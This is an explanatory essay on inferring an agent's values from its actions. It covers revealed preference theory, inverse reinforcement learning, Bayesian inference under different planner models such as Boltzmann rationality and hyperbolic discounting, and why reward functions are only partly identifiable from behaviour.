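# Inferring an Agent's Values from a Few Actions: When the Conclusion Can Be Trusted

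## How actions become evidence about values

Preference inference is the problem of working out what an agent values from what it does. The agent can be a shopper, a mouse, a driver or a computer program. The observer sees only the agent's actions and has to infer why it chose them over others. Economists have studied the problem since the 1930s as revealed preference, and computer scientists since about 2000 as inverse reinforcement learning. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give two examples: an experimental psychologist who wants to understand what motivates a mouse, and a marketer who watches visitors to a website to learn what various offers are worth to them.

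People infer values from actions so often that they easily miss the assumptions involved. Suppose a woman takes the stairs to her office every morning and a colleague concludes that she likes the exercise. The colleague may be right, but has also assumed that she knows about the lift, that the lift works, that she decides each morning rather than following a habit, and that a taste for exercise is more common than a fear of lifts. If any of these assumptions is wrong, her taking the stairs is evidence for something else.

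### Utility, planner and policy

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent values more. When behaviour runs over many steps, researchers usually assign numbers to the steps and call this a reward function. The numbers represent only the agent's order of preference and, in some models, how strong each preference is. The terms don't imply that the agent feels pleasure, or that utility is something it tries to accumulate.

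A planner is the rule that turns an agent's utility into behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls this a "behavioural model". A planner need not involve any planning, so a rule that picks actions at random counts as one, as does a rule that always picks the best action. A planner produces a policy, which specifies what the agent does, or with what probability, in every situation it might meet. The observer sees a few actions, which are a small sample of the policy, and tries to infer the utility from them.

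Most of the formal work places the agent in a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from each state to each other state under each action, a reward function, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 one step later and 8.1 two steps later. An optimal agent follows the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Amin and Singh use "environment" for everything in the process except the reward function, which is convenient because the observer usually knows the environment and is looking for the rewards.

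### Bayes' rule and its three inputs

The standard way to reason from actions to utilities is Bayes' rule. The observer begins with a prior, a probability for each candidate utility function before seeing the agent do anything. For each candidate the observer then asks how probable the observed actions would be if that candidate were true. This second number is the likelihood. Multiplying the two gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate after the observation:

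P(utility | actions) ∝ P(actions | utility, planner) × P(utility)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The observer computes the product on the right for every candidate, then divides each product by their total so that the probabilities add up to one. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir brought this approach to inverse reinforcement learning. They combined prior knowledge with evidence from an expert's actions to produce a probability distribution over reward functions, where earlier methods had picked a single one.

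The posterior over utility functions depends on a planner, a prior over utility functions, and the observed actions. The planner, which is a rule for getting from utilities to actions, is the easiest to overlook. A utility function only specifies what things are worth, so it gives no likelihood for an action without a planner. The posterior is therefore conditional on the planner, and an observer who assumes the wrong one will still get probabilities that add up to one.

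In a small example, an agent chooses three times between one good now and a different good later, and each time it takes the one now. An observer considers two hypotheses about what the goods are worth to the agent. The good now is worth 1 under both, while the good later is worth 0 under H1 and 2 under H2. The observer has no reason to favour either hypothesis, so gives each a prior of one half.

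The observer assumes that a planner is patient, meaning that it values the good later at its full worth, and Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value times a rationality parameter, beta. At a beta of zero the agent chooses at random, and as beta grows it picks the better option more reliably. Here beta is 2. Under H1 the good now has a weight of e² (about 7.39) and the good later has a weight of e⁰ (1), so the agent takes the good now with probability 7.39/8.39, or 0.881. Under H2 the good later has a weight of e⁴ (about 54.6), so the probability of taking the good now falls to 0.119.

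| | H1 (now 1, later 0) | H2 (now 1, later 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of taking the good now, once | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Probability of taking it three times running | 0.683 | 0.0017 |
| Posterior | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Each choice of the good now multiplies the odds in favour of H1 by e², about 7.4. The probability of H1 rises to 0.88 after one choice, 0.98 after two, and 0.998 after three, so the observer is almost certain after only three observations.

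If the observer now has to choose for the agent, it should hand over the immediate good. Regret is the value lost, measured by the true utility, when the observer acts on a different utility. If H2 is true, the agent receives something worth 1 instead of something worth 2, so the regret is 1. The observer puts the probability of H2 at about 1 in 400, so the expected regret is about 0.0025, provided its model of the agent's planner is accurate.

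### From revealed preference to inverse reinforcement learning

The economist Paul Samuelson, who started the formal study of such inferences in 1938, wanted to get rid of utility altogether. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), economists of the time derived what people buy from what they prefer, and Samuelson objected that nobody could observe or measure preferences. He tried to derive the same laws of demand from restrictions on choices alone. According to *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, the classical models start with preferences and derive choices from them, whereas revealed preference theory starts with choices and treats a preference ordering as only a formal way of representing them.

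The best-known restriction is the weak axiom of revealed preference: if an agent takes *a* when it could have had *b*, it must not take *b* on another occasion when it could have had *a*. Samuelson could not recover all the consequences of utility theory in this way. Hendrik Houthakker did so in 1950 by adding further restrictions, showing that for any agent whose choices satisfy them, some utility function yields the same demand. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite record of choices. Beck observes that a programme intended to eliminate utility thus ended up with tools for deriving it from choice data. Economists now fit a utility function to people's choices from some menus and use it to predict what they would choose from others.

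In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the machine searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) posed the reverse problem of inferring the reward function from observed behaviour. The paper drew on economics, and its references include Thomas Sargent's 1978 work on estimating firms' demand for labour over time and a paper by John Rust that asks whether people behave as the theory of optimal sequential choice requires.

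Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formulated the problem as it is still posed. The observer is given an environment and a policy, assumes that the policy is optimal, and looks for the reward function. Ng and Russell characterised the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal and offered three algorithms for picking one, the last of which needs only a finite set of observed runs rather than the whole policy. The main difficulty, which they called degeneracy, is that the set is large and observing more of the same optimal behaviour does not shrink it to a single member. As a rule of thumb, they chose the reward function under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the widest margin. This makes the answer unique, but it gives no independent reason to think that the answer is the agent's actual reward function.

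### Predicting an agent and acting for it

Ng and Russell had two uses in mind, learning a skill from an expert and finding out what a natural system is optimising, and these require different kinds of trust in the result. An observer may want to predict what the agent will do next, or may want to know what the agent wants well enough to act on its behalf, for example by choosing a gift, running an errand, or setting the goal of a machine that will serve it.

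In the example with the two goods, an observer who weights the two hypotheses by their posteriors expects the agent to take the immediate good on a fourth occasion with probability 0.88. Now suppose a different agent values the delayed good at 2 but gives no weight to anything it must wait for. The delayed good counts as 0 when it decides, so it takes the immediate good with probability 0.881, the same as the patient agent of H1. An observer who mistakes this agent for the patient one will still predict its choices between now and later as well as anyone could. But if the observer can give the agent either good immediately, the observer will pick the one worth 1 instead of the one worth 2, a regret of 1. Even a thousand more observations of the same choice would not prevent this mistake, because both agents take the immediate good with the same probability.

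For much of the technical literature, predicting the agent's behavior is enough. Amin and Singh note that earlier work using several environments ultimately aimed only to mimic or predict the agent, which they call a perfectly reasonable objective but not their own. Skalse and Abate make the same distinction. They say that inferred preferences need to match the demonstrator's true intentions when the purpose is to understand what the agent wants, but that the match does not fundamentally matter for imitation, as long as the preferences help with it.

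An observer can sometimes serve an agent's values without learning what they are. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's, judged by the expert's own unknown reward function, even though the algorithm may never recover that function. This works because a learner that brings about the same things as the expert, as often as the expert does, earns about the same score whatever the scoring rule. But the learner is only guaranteed to do about as well as the expert, so if the expert does badly by its own values, the learner does too. The guarantee also doesn't extend to a new environment, where there may be no expert behaviour to match.

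The main reason to infer the reward function itself is that it can be used in new environments. Ng and Russell argued that the reward function is the most transferable definition of a task, in a remark quoted by The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to AI safety, setting out a research programme for building machines that behave as their users intend. It separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it, so that the user's intentions go into a reward function, which a machine can then pursue by means the user would never have thought of. The paper explicitly assumes that a machine can learn those intentions accurately enough, on the grounds that most humans manage to learn what others want. Skalse and Abate are less hopeful. They think a complete account of how human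 preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology, while most algorithms assume some form of noisy optimality. The human example shows that the inference is possible, but not that a few actions and a simple planner are enough, since people draw on a lifetime of knowledge about other people.

### Pattern or cause?

The discussion so far has treated a preference as something behind an agent's choices that an observer tries to infer. Many economists deny that any such thing exists, at least as far as economics goes, and philosophers still disagree about whether they are right. *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma, 2021) describes the two positions. On the behavioural interpretation, saying that an agent prefers *a* to *b* means only that it does, or would, choose *a* when it faces a choice between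 them. On the mentalistic interpretation, it describes the agent's state of mind: the agent likes *a* more, or judges it better all things considered.

The usual objection to the behavioural view is that a choice reveals a preference only to someone who knows what the agent believed, so the preference cannot simply be the choice. In an example Beck takes from Thoma, Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi paste, believing it is avocado cream. Anyone who infers that Sam prefers wasabi will be badly wrong about what Sam chooses at the next meal. A further objection is that if a preference for the vegetarian dish is just the choice of that dish, it cannot explain why anyone chose it.

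The philosopher Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argued that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference, and found the clearest problem with it in games. When one player moves first and another then determines the outcome, the first player's best move depends on how she ranks outcomes that only the other player can choose between. She must have preferences among these outcomes, but she never faces a choice that could reveal those preferences.

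*Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) challenges the theory's foundation by arguing that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. The standard illustration is a polite dinner guest who takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but takes an apple when two are left. This violates the weak axiom, because the guest chose nothing over an apple and then an apple over nothing. Yet the choices make sense if the guest thinks it is rude to take the last apple.

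A defender of revealed preference can reply that the guest faced different options, since taking the last apple is different from taking one of two. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies similarly to the objection from belief. She grants what she calls a limited mentalism: the observer must describe the options in a way that fits the agent's beliefs, so that Sam chose a spoonful of supposed avocado. The description must also include any feature of the situation that would change the agent's choice if the agent believed it was present. Preference is still choice, but between options under the right descriptions. Beck answers that some features change the choice and others do not, obviously because the agent cares about them, and so the theory has reintroduced preferences under another name. Beck seems right about why the features matter, but Thoma can still say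 that an observer could discover them by watching choices and asking about beliefs, without a theory of motives.

The behavioural view has the advantage of applying widely, because it makes no claim about the mechanism behind a choice. It can cover people who choose from habit, on impulse, out of duty or after long thought, as well as rats and pigeons, to which researchers have applied decision theory with some success. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2024) holds that preferences are an agent's overall rankings of alternatives by everything the agent finds relevant, but he concedes part of this point. He accepts that committees, other animals and robots may have preferences in the sense of dispositions that depend on beliefs, in which case the mentalistic account covers only human preferences.

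The two views differ on what it takes to trust an inference from behaviour. For the behaviourist, the question is whether the observed choices predict the agent's other choices. An agent that ignores a good when it is delayed differs from one that has no use for that good only because the two would choose differently if both goods on offer came at once. Three choices between now and later are too few to reveal this difference, but a more varied sample would. However, the behaviourist cannot say that the agent that ignores the delayed good is making a mistake. It takes that good when there is no wait and the other good when there is, and neither choice shows that the other is wrong.

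For the mentalist, utility is part of what causes an agent's choices, so an observer can describe every observed choice correctly and still be wrong about the utility. Beck describes someone who drinks coffee on ordinary days and tea before an important meeting. An observer who sees only ordinary days can write down a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea. This function fits the record perfectly, but it is false as a claim about what produces the choices, because it rules out the mechanism that responds to meetings.

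Mentalism alone does not settle what counts as a mistake. In Hausman's account, preferences include everything that influences a choice except beliefs and constraints, so an agent can go wrong through a false belief but never by choosing against its preferences. Impatience would then be part of what the agent prefers. Hausman also distinguishes what an agent prefers from what makes it better off, since a voter may want one party to win the Senate while knowing that the other would serve her own interests better. An observer who hopes to act for the agent therefore has to decide whether to respect its neglect of later benefits as a taste or correct it as an error. When applying Bayes' rule, the observer makes that decision in specifying the planner, before using any action as evidence.

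## The assumed model of how the agent chooses

The planner that the observer assumes determines how much each action can teach, and in some cases whether it can teach anything.

### From one action to a likelihood

To compute the likelihood of a candidate utility function, the observer works out how much an agent with that utility would value each available action. A choice rule converts these values into probabilities, and the likelihood is the probability of the action the agent took. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) applies this procedure to animated characters, updating the probability of each hypothesis about their goals after every move.

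In a sequential problem, an action's value includes what it leads to. Researchers write the value of action a in state s as Q(s, a), and for a perfect optimiser they compute it with the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state, because a perfect optimiser expects to keep choosing perfectly. The optimiser takes the action with the highest Q with probability 1, or splits its choices evenly between actions that tie for the highest. Any other action has a likelihood of zero, so a single mistake by a real agent permanently rules out its true utility function. Rawat and Rust (2026) also point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in real data, people in the same observed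 situation typically make different choices, which a deterministic rule cannot explain.

The Boltzmann-rational agent computes the same values but gives every action some probability:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

The sum runs over all available actions b. The agent often takes an action slightly worse than the best one and rarely takes one that is much worse.

The maximum-causal-entropy agent uses the same choice rule with different values. It maximises reward plus a bonus for the entropy of its own choices, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over the available actions. In its Bellman equation, as *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows, a smoother function replaces the maximum:

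Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q_soft(s, b))

The two planners agree when the agent makes a single choice, but they differ when one choice leads to another. Suppose an agent can go left to a room with one prize or right to a room with ten doors and a prize behind each. All eleven prizes are worth 1, beta is 2, and there is no discounting. The Boltzmann-rational agent values both rooms at 1, so it goes left half the time and reaches each prize on the right with probability 0.05. The maximum-causal-entropy agent values the room on the right at 1 + ½ log 10, or about 2.15, and reaches each of the eleven prizes with probability 1/11.

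Rawat and Rust consider the Boltzmann-rational result a defect, because paths with fewer branches get more probability even when their total rewards are equal. But the maximum-causal-entropy agent can favor the side with worse prizes. If the ten prizes on the right are worth only 0.9 each, so that the best prize is on the left, it goes right 89% of the time, compared with 45% for the Boltzmann-rational agent. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes more generally that maximum-causal-entropy agents may take suboptimal actions with high probability.

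There are two common explanations of why an agent would value a room more for having more doors. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) interprets this extra value as the value of being able to choose rather than having an outcome imposed. Economists suppose instead that each option's reward includes a changing part that the agent sees and the observer does not, so more doors mean more chances of an unexpectedly high reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two accounts give the same choice probabilities when their noise settings match, so no record of behaviour can distinguish them.

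The explanation for an apparently inferior choice matters, however, to an observer who wants to act for the agent. If the agent had private reasons, the choice was the best one for it at that moment, and the observer should not correct it. Correcting the choice would help if the agent made a mistake, which is how the Boltzmann-rational model is usually interpreted.

Two agents can both be called "Boltzmann-rational" and still calculate values differently. In *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), the agent's values allow for its own later slips. At a beta of 2, a room where the agent chooses between a prize worth 1 and a prize worth 0 is worth 0.88 to that agent, 1 to the Boltzmann-rational agent described above, and 1.06 to the maximum-causal-entropy agent.

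### Strong preference or reliable choice

In all of these noisy planners, beta and the utilities affect choices only through their product, so multiplying every utility by ten and dividing beta by ten leaves every choice probability unchanged. An agent that values the good now at 1 and the good later at 0 takes the good now with probability 0.881 if its beta is 2. So does an agent that values the goods at 10 and 0 and has a beta of 0.2. Observing their choices therefore can't distinguish the first agent, which has a mild preference and chooses carefully, from the second, which has a strong preference and chooses carelessly.

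Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated agent whose beta stays fixed at 100. When the two rewards in its environment rise from 1 each to 4 each, the agent behaves more like a perfect optimiser. An observer could easily conclude that the agent had become more competent, although only the rewards had changed.

The usual solution is to fix the scale by convention. Kang sets the scale of the noise to one, so utilities are measured in units of noise. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) keeps both the utility scale and the noise in its equations, but the choice probabilities depend only on their ratio. Neither approach lets an observer tell which of two agents cares more.

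If beta stays the same, we can still infer the relative sizes of one agent's preferences. If someone chooses tea over coffee with odds of e² to 1 and coffee over water with odds of e⁴ to 1, the gap between coffee and water is twice the gap between tea and coffee, whatever beta is. But people may well choose more reliably in some situations than in others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare pairs of answers from a language model and a second model learns to score answers from the comparisons. Researchers typically use one fixed beta for all the comparisons. If people rush through the medical questions, for example, those choices will be noisier, and the scores will make it look as if people care less about medical answers.

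### Planners with a direction to their errors

A Boltzmann-rational agent makes random errors whose probabilities depend only on how much value each action loses. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman argue in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) that human errors are more systematic. Their example is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats this person as a planner with random noise could predict the smoking well and still infer the wrong values.

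Hyperbolic discounting is a well-studied bias in how agents value delayed rewards. It divides the value of a reward at delay d by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k equal to 1 and d in days, an agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which it values at only $55. It also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 it switches to the $100. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) notes that exponential discounting, the kind used in the standard Markov decision process, is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

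The agent's choices depend on both the discount formula and what it expects itself to do later. Skalse and Abate give the example of a gym membership that costs 1, exercise that costs 16 one step later, and benefits worth 30 one step after that. With k equal to 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so it seems worthwhile. After buying the membership, the agent faces an immediate cost of 16 for a benefit now discounted to 15, so it prefers to go home.

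A naive agent does not foresee this, so it buys the membership and never exercises. A sophisticated agent predicts that it would give up and goes straight home. A resolute agent sticks to its original plan and exercises. All three have the same rewards and discounting. An observer who sees the sophisticated agent walk past the gym, and assumes the agent would follow through on a good plan, will underestimate how much the agent values fitness.

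Evans and colleagues build this difference into a noisy planner. Their naive agent assumes its future self will discount from today's standpoint, whereas the sophisticated agent assumes its future self will start again from a delay of zero. In their example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth has similar preferences but takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If Alice is naive and not just erratic, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them when she passed the shop. Her actions therefore put both a lower and an upper limit on how much she values the café.

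Real people probably fall between these types. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) describes partially naive agents, who misjudge how strong their present bias is, and cites evidence that most people underestimate theirs.

An agent can also plan too few steps ahead. Chan and colleagues model this by stopping the Bellman calculation after h steps, so the agent counts everything within that horizon equally and nothing beyond it. In a small grid with a hole and two rewards, a perfect optimiser always goes around the hole towards the larger reward, worth 4. An agent with a horizon of five steps goes for the smaller reward, worth 1, if it is there. An observer who does not know about the horizon would take this as evidence that the agent prefers the smaller reward.

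### What the agent believed and which options it had

Every planner computes values from transition probabilities and a list of available actions. The observer usually knows the true probabilities and the full list, but the agent chooses according to the probabilities it believes and the actions it has noticed.

Evans and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs as probabilities over possible states of the world, which the agent updates as it sees more. Suppose Beth's long route leads towards a noodle shop that has closed. She may be avoiding doughnuts, or she may want noodles and not know that the shop has closed. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), the likelihood of an action depends on both the agent's goal and its beliefs, and the observer infers the two together. Chan and colleagues model more persistent errors, such as optimism, where the agent inflates the probability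 of good outcomes in proportion to the exponential of their value.

Economists often assume rational expectations instead, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that recent methods still make this assumption implicitly, even when they never estimate those probabilities. They also describe how Axel Anderson and colleagues avoided it by assuming that professional tennis players want to win the game, then using the players' serves to infer what they believed about where to aim. Researchers usually do the reverse, assuming the agent's beliefs in order to infer its values.

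The list of options raises the same difficulty. An agent may choose well from the options it has noticed and miss a better one. If C stands for a possible set of noticed options, the likelihood of an action is:

P(a) = Σ P(the agent notices C) × P(a | the agent chooses from C)

If the woman who takes the stairs to her office had never noticed the lift, she would take the stairs with probability 1, however much she might prefer the lift. Her choice would then be no evidence about her taste for exercise.

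Some models treat attention as something the agent chooses. Rawat and Rust describe work by William Hoiles and colleagues in which the agent decides how much costly information to acquire, and the observer tries to infer both the information cost and the rewards. Skalse and Abate cite research showing that a wrong assumption about the agent's available options can sometimes be catastrophic for the inference.

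### The same three choices under other planners

In the running example, the agent chose an immediate good worth 1 over a later good three times. The later good is worth 0 under H1 and 2 under H2. The observer can repeat the calculation for different planners, keeping beta at 2 and the prior odds even, and changing only how much weight the agent gives the later good or whether it may have overlooked that good.

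| Assumed planner | Probability of the three choices under H1 | Under H2 | Posterior for H1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.683 | 0.0017 | 0.998 |
| Weights the later good by 0.3 | 0.683 | 0.328 | 0.675 |
| Ignores the later good | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.5 |
| Patient, but with an even chance of never having noticed the later good | 0.842 | 0.501 | 0.627 |

A hyperbolic discounter with k of about 2.3 would weight a good one step away by 0.3. Under H2, the later good would then be worth 0.6 to the agent, so it would usually take the immediate good under either hypothesis. Each such choice would multiply the odds for H1 by only 1.28, compared with 7.4 for the patient planner. The observer would need 25 of these choices to become as confident as it was after three by the patient planner.

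If the agent ignores the later good altogether, its choices provide no information about whether H1 or H2 is true, so the posterior stays at one half after any number of choices.

These differences also affect what the observer should do for the agent. With a posterior of 0.675 for H1, handing over the good now is still the better choice, but the expected regret is 0.325, more than a hundred times the figure under the patient-planner model. With a posterior of one half, the two goods have equal expected value, so the observer has no reason to choose one over the other.

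Noise helps the observer when the weight is 0.3. A perfect optimiser with that weight would take the good now every time under both hypotheses, so its choices would leave the posterior at one half. The noisy agent takes the good now somewhat less often if H2 is true, and the observer learns from this difference. Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments a perfect optimiser's behaviour reveals nothing about its rewards, while a Boltzmann-rational agent's full policy identifies them exactly if the observer has the right planner.

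An observer who is unsure which row of the table applies can give each planner a prior probability and infer the planner and the utility together. That would not help much here, because the agent took the good now all three times, and every planner in the table makes that fairly likely under at least one of the hypotheses.

### How Boltzmann rationality became the default

Researchers in several fields derived the Boltzmann formula in different ways. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that the odds between two options should not depend on what else is available, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Pitis uses a version of Luce's argument in which the odds depend only on the difference in value. The odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C, so when two differences in value are added, their odds must be multiplied. Among rules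 that favour better options, only an exponential one does this, and beta is its only free constant.

In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden modeled an agent that makes no mistakes. It adds a private random term to the value of each option and takes the option with the highest total. If the terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped with a longer tail on the right, then to an observer who can't see them, the agent's choices follow exactly the Boltzmann probabilities. Economists call this model the logit, and John Rust extended it to sequential decisions in 1987. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that the Gumbel assumption is restrictive but say that it greatly reduces the computation, whereas normally distributed noise gives no such simple formula.

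Brian Ziebart and colleagues reached a similar formula in 2008 from the observer's side. Many policies can match the average features of an expert's behaviour, such as how often a driver uses motorways. Ziebart's group chose the policy with the greatest entropy because it adds the fewest assumptions. Rawat and Rust report that the method correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in a test set of Pittsburgh taxi journeys. The original version also counted randomness in the environment as entropy, which biased it towards risk, so in 2010 the group introduced causal entropy to remove that bias.

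In cognitive science, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum used the same kind of calculation in 2009 to explain how people understand one another. In their account, called inverse planning, people infer someone's goal by asking which goal would make that person's actions a sensible plan.

The Boltzmann model can also be justified by an agent's limited resources. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites work by Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun showing that a Boltzmann policy is optimal for an agent that starts out indifferent between its actions and can put only limited effort into finding out which are good. The paper adds that the model has been widely used to explain how people bet and which adverts they look at.

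The derivations of this formula depend on different assumptions, so their number makes it look better supported than it is. McFadden attributes the randomness in choices to reasons the observer can't see, Ortega and Braun to the agent's limited effort, and Ziebart to the observer's caution. Pitis offers the axioms as a guide to designing artificial agents, not as a description of people. The formula can predict taxi routes well, but that doesn't establish which of these explanations is true of the drivers.

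### What the default leaves out

Luce's condition fails when options resemble each other, an objection that the economist Gérard Debreu raised in 1960. Suppose a traveller is indifferent between a train and a red bus and takes each half the time. Then a blue bus is added, identical to the red one except for its colour. The Boltzmann formula predicts that the traveller will choose each option a third of the time, but the traveller will presumably still take the train half the time and split the rest between the buses. An observer who assumes a beta of 2 would then infer that the traveller values the train 0.35 more than either bus, even though the traveller has no preference.

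Systematic bias is a different problem, which Horter and colleagues try to handle within the Boltzmann model. They use a language model to estimate how likely it is that a bias influenced each human comparison, and lower beta where bias seems likely. The observer then learns less from a biased choice, but lowering beta cannot make it draw the opposite conclusion, as Evans and colleagues do when they count Alice's trip to the doughnut shop as evidence that she prefers the café. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, treating a systematically biased agent as merely noisy sometimes gave worse results than ignoring its behaviour and keeping the prior.

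The formula also doesn't account for an agent that is still learning what it likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that Boltzmann rationality describes an inability to optimise a known reward, and is not in itself a model of learning or exploration. If a newcomer tries every restaurant in town once to gather information, an observer who assumes a fixed beta would conclude that the newcomer doesn't much care where to eat.

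Finally, the Boltzmann-rational agent computes the exact long-run value of every action, which in chess would require solving the game, and errs only in choosing among them. Most human players go wrong earlier, in judging what the moves are worth. Rawat and Rust note that programs which beat every human at chess show that people are not perfect optimisers, and they find little work on inferring the rewards of agents who settle for a good enough option. An observer who applies the Boltzmann model to a beginner's blunders can attribute them to a low beta or to a weak desire to win. Because only the product of beta and the strength of that desire affects the moves, the observer cannot tell from the games which explanation is right.

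## What complete knowledge of behaviour leaves undetermined

An observer who knew the beginner's planner could tell whether the blunders came from poor judgement or from not caring much about winning. But even if the observer has the right planner, including the right beta, and has watched long enough to know the agent's whole policy, many different reward functions still fit that policy exactly.

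### Rewards that fit a perfect optimiser

The simplest reward function that fits is a constant. Ng and Russell noted in 2000 that if every state pays the same, every policy is optimal, so a constant reward is consistent with anything a perfect optimiser does. Their test for whether a reward function R makes a policy π optimal shows why. With one reward per state, R passes if, for every action a,

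(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state to an agent that follows the policy. The inequality means that no single departure from the policy leads, on average, to better states. If the reward is constant, all states have the same value, so the left-hand side is zero and every policy satisfies the inequality.

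Amin and Singh point out that no algorithm can avoid this. An indifferent agent may do anything, including what an agent with strong preferences would do, so an algorithm that always recognised indifferent agents would have to misjudge some agents that do have preferences. They therefore require an algorithm to find the right reward function only when that function is not constant.

Excluding constants still leaves a very large set. Skalse and Abate describe all of it with a recipe. The observer assigns each state s any value ψ(s) at all, and then chooses rewards so that

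E[R(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that were already optimal and only for those. E stands for the expected value over the possible next states s′. The optimal actions must deliver exactly the assigned value and the other actions must deliver less, but the recipe puts no limit on how much less.

If an agent always takes tea when tea, coffee and water are on offer, we can tell that tea is its favourite but not whether it prefers coffee to water. Skalse and Abate prove that in every environment except one with a single state and two actions, where knowing the best action gives the whole ranking, some pairs of reward functions have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently. An assistant that cannot carry out an optimal policy may therefore have no basis for choosing between two worse ones.

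This result assumes that the agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time. If the agent can always choose the same one of several equally good actions, the observer cannot tell a tie from a strict preference and may not recover the full set of optimal policies.

### What a noisy agent gives away

A noisy agent's policy contains more information than a noiseless agent's. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy, an observer who knows beta can use the odds between two actions in the same state to work out how much better one is than the other. The observer can also rule out a constant reward if the agent favours some actions, because a constant reward would make it choose evenly.

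The odds do not show how good one state is compared with another. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the observer has 100 rewards to find if each depends on the state and the action. The probabilities in each state must add up to one, so each state supplies four independent numbers, or 80 in all. That leaves 20 numbers free, one for each state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, make this exact for the maximum-causal-entropy agent. The reward functions that fit a policy π are those of the form

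r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where v can be any function that gives each state a number. Each choice of v yields one reward function, and v is then the value that the agent attaches to each state. The policy itself contains no information about v. Cao and colleagues trace the difficulty to the way an action's value combines the immediate reward with the value of what comes later. Behaviour shows the total but not how it divides.

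The observer can even set v to zero everywhere. The reward for each action is then the logarithm of its probability, divided by beta. An agent with these rewards gains nothing by looking ahead, and in each state it likes the actions it takes more often better than the others. Rewards of this kind can fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, including the policy of an agent carrying out a long and careful plan.

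### Moving reward between steps and between results

The free numbers correspond to an operation called potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. The observer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for each move to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Each step adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters to its reward and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole path, the amount added on entering each state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, so only the potential of the starting state remains. All paths from the same start therefore gain or lose the same amount, and the agent's preferences between them don't change. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which all potentials are equal.

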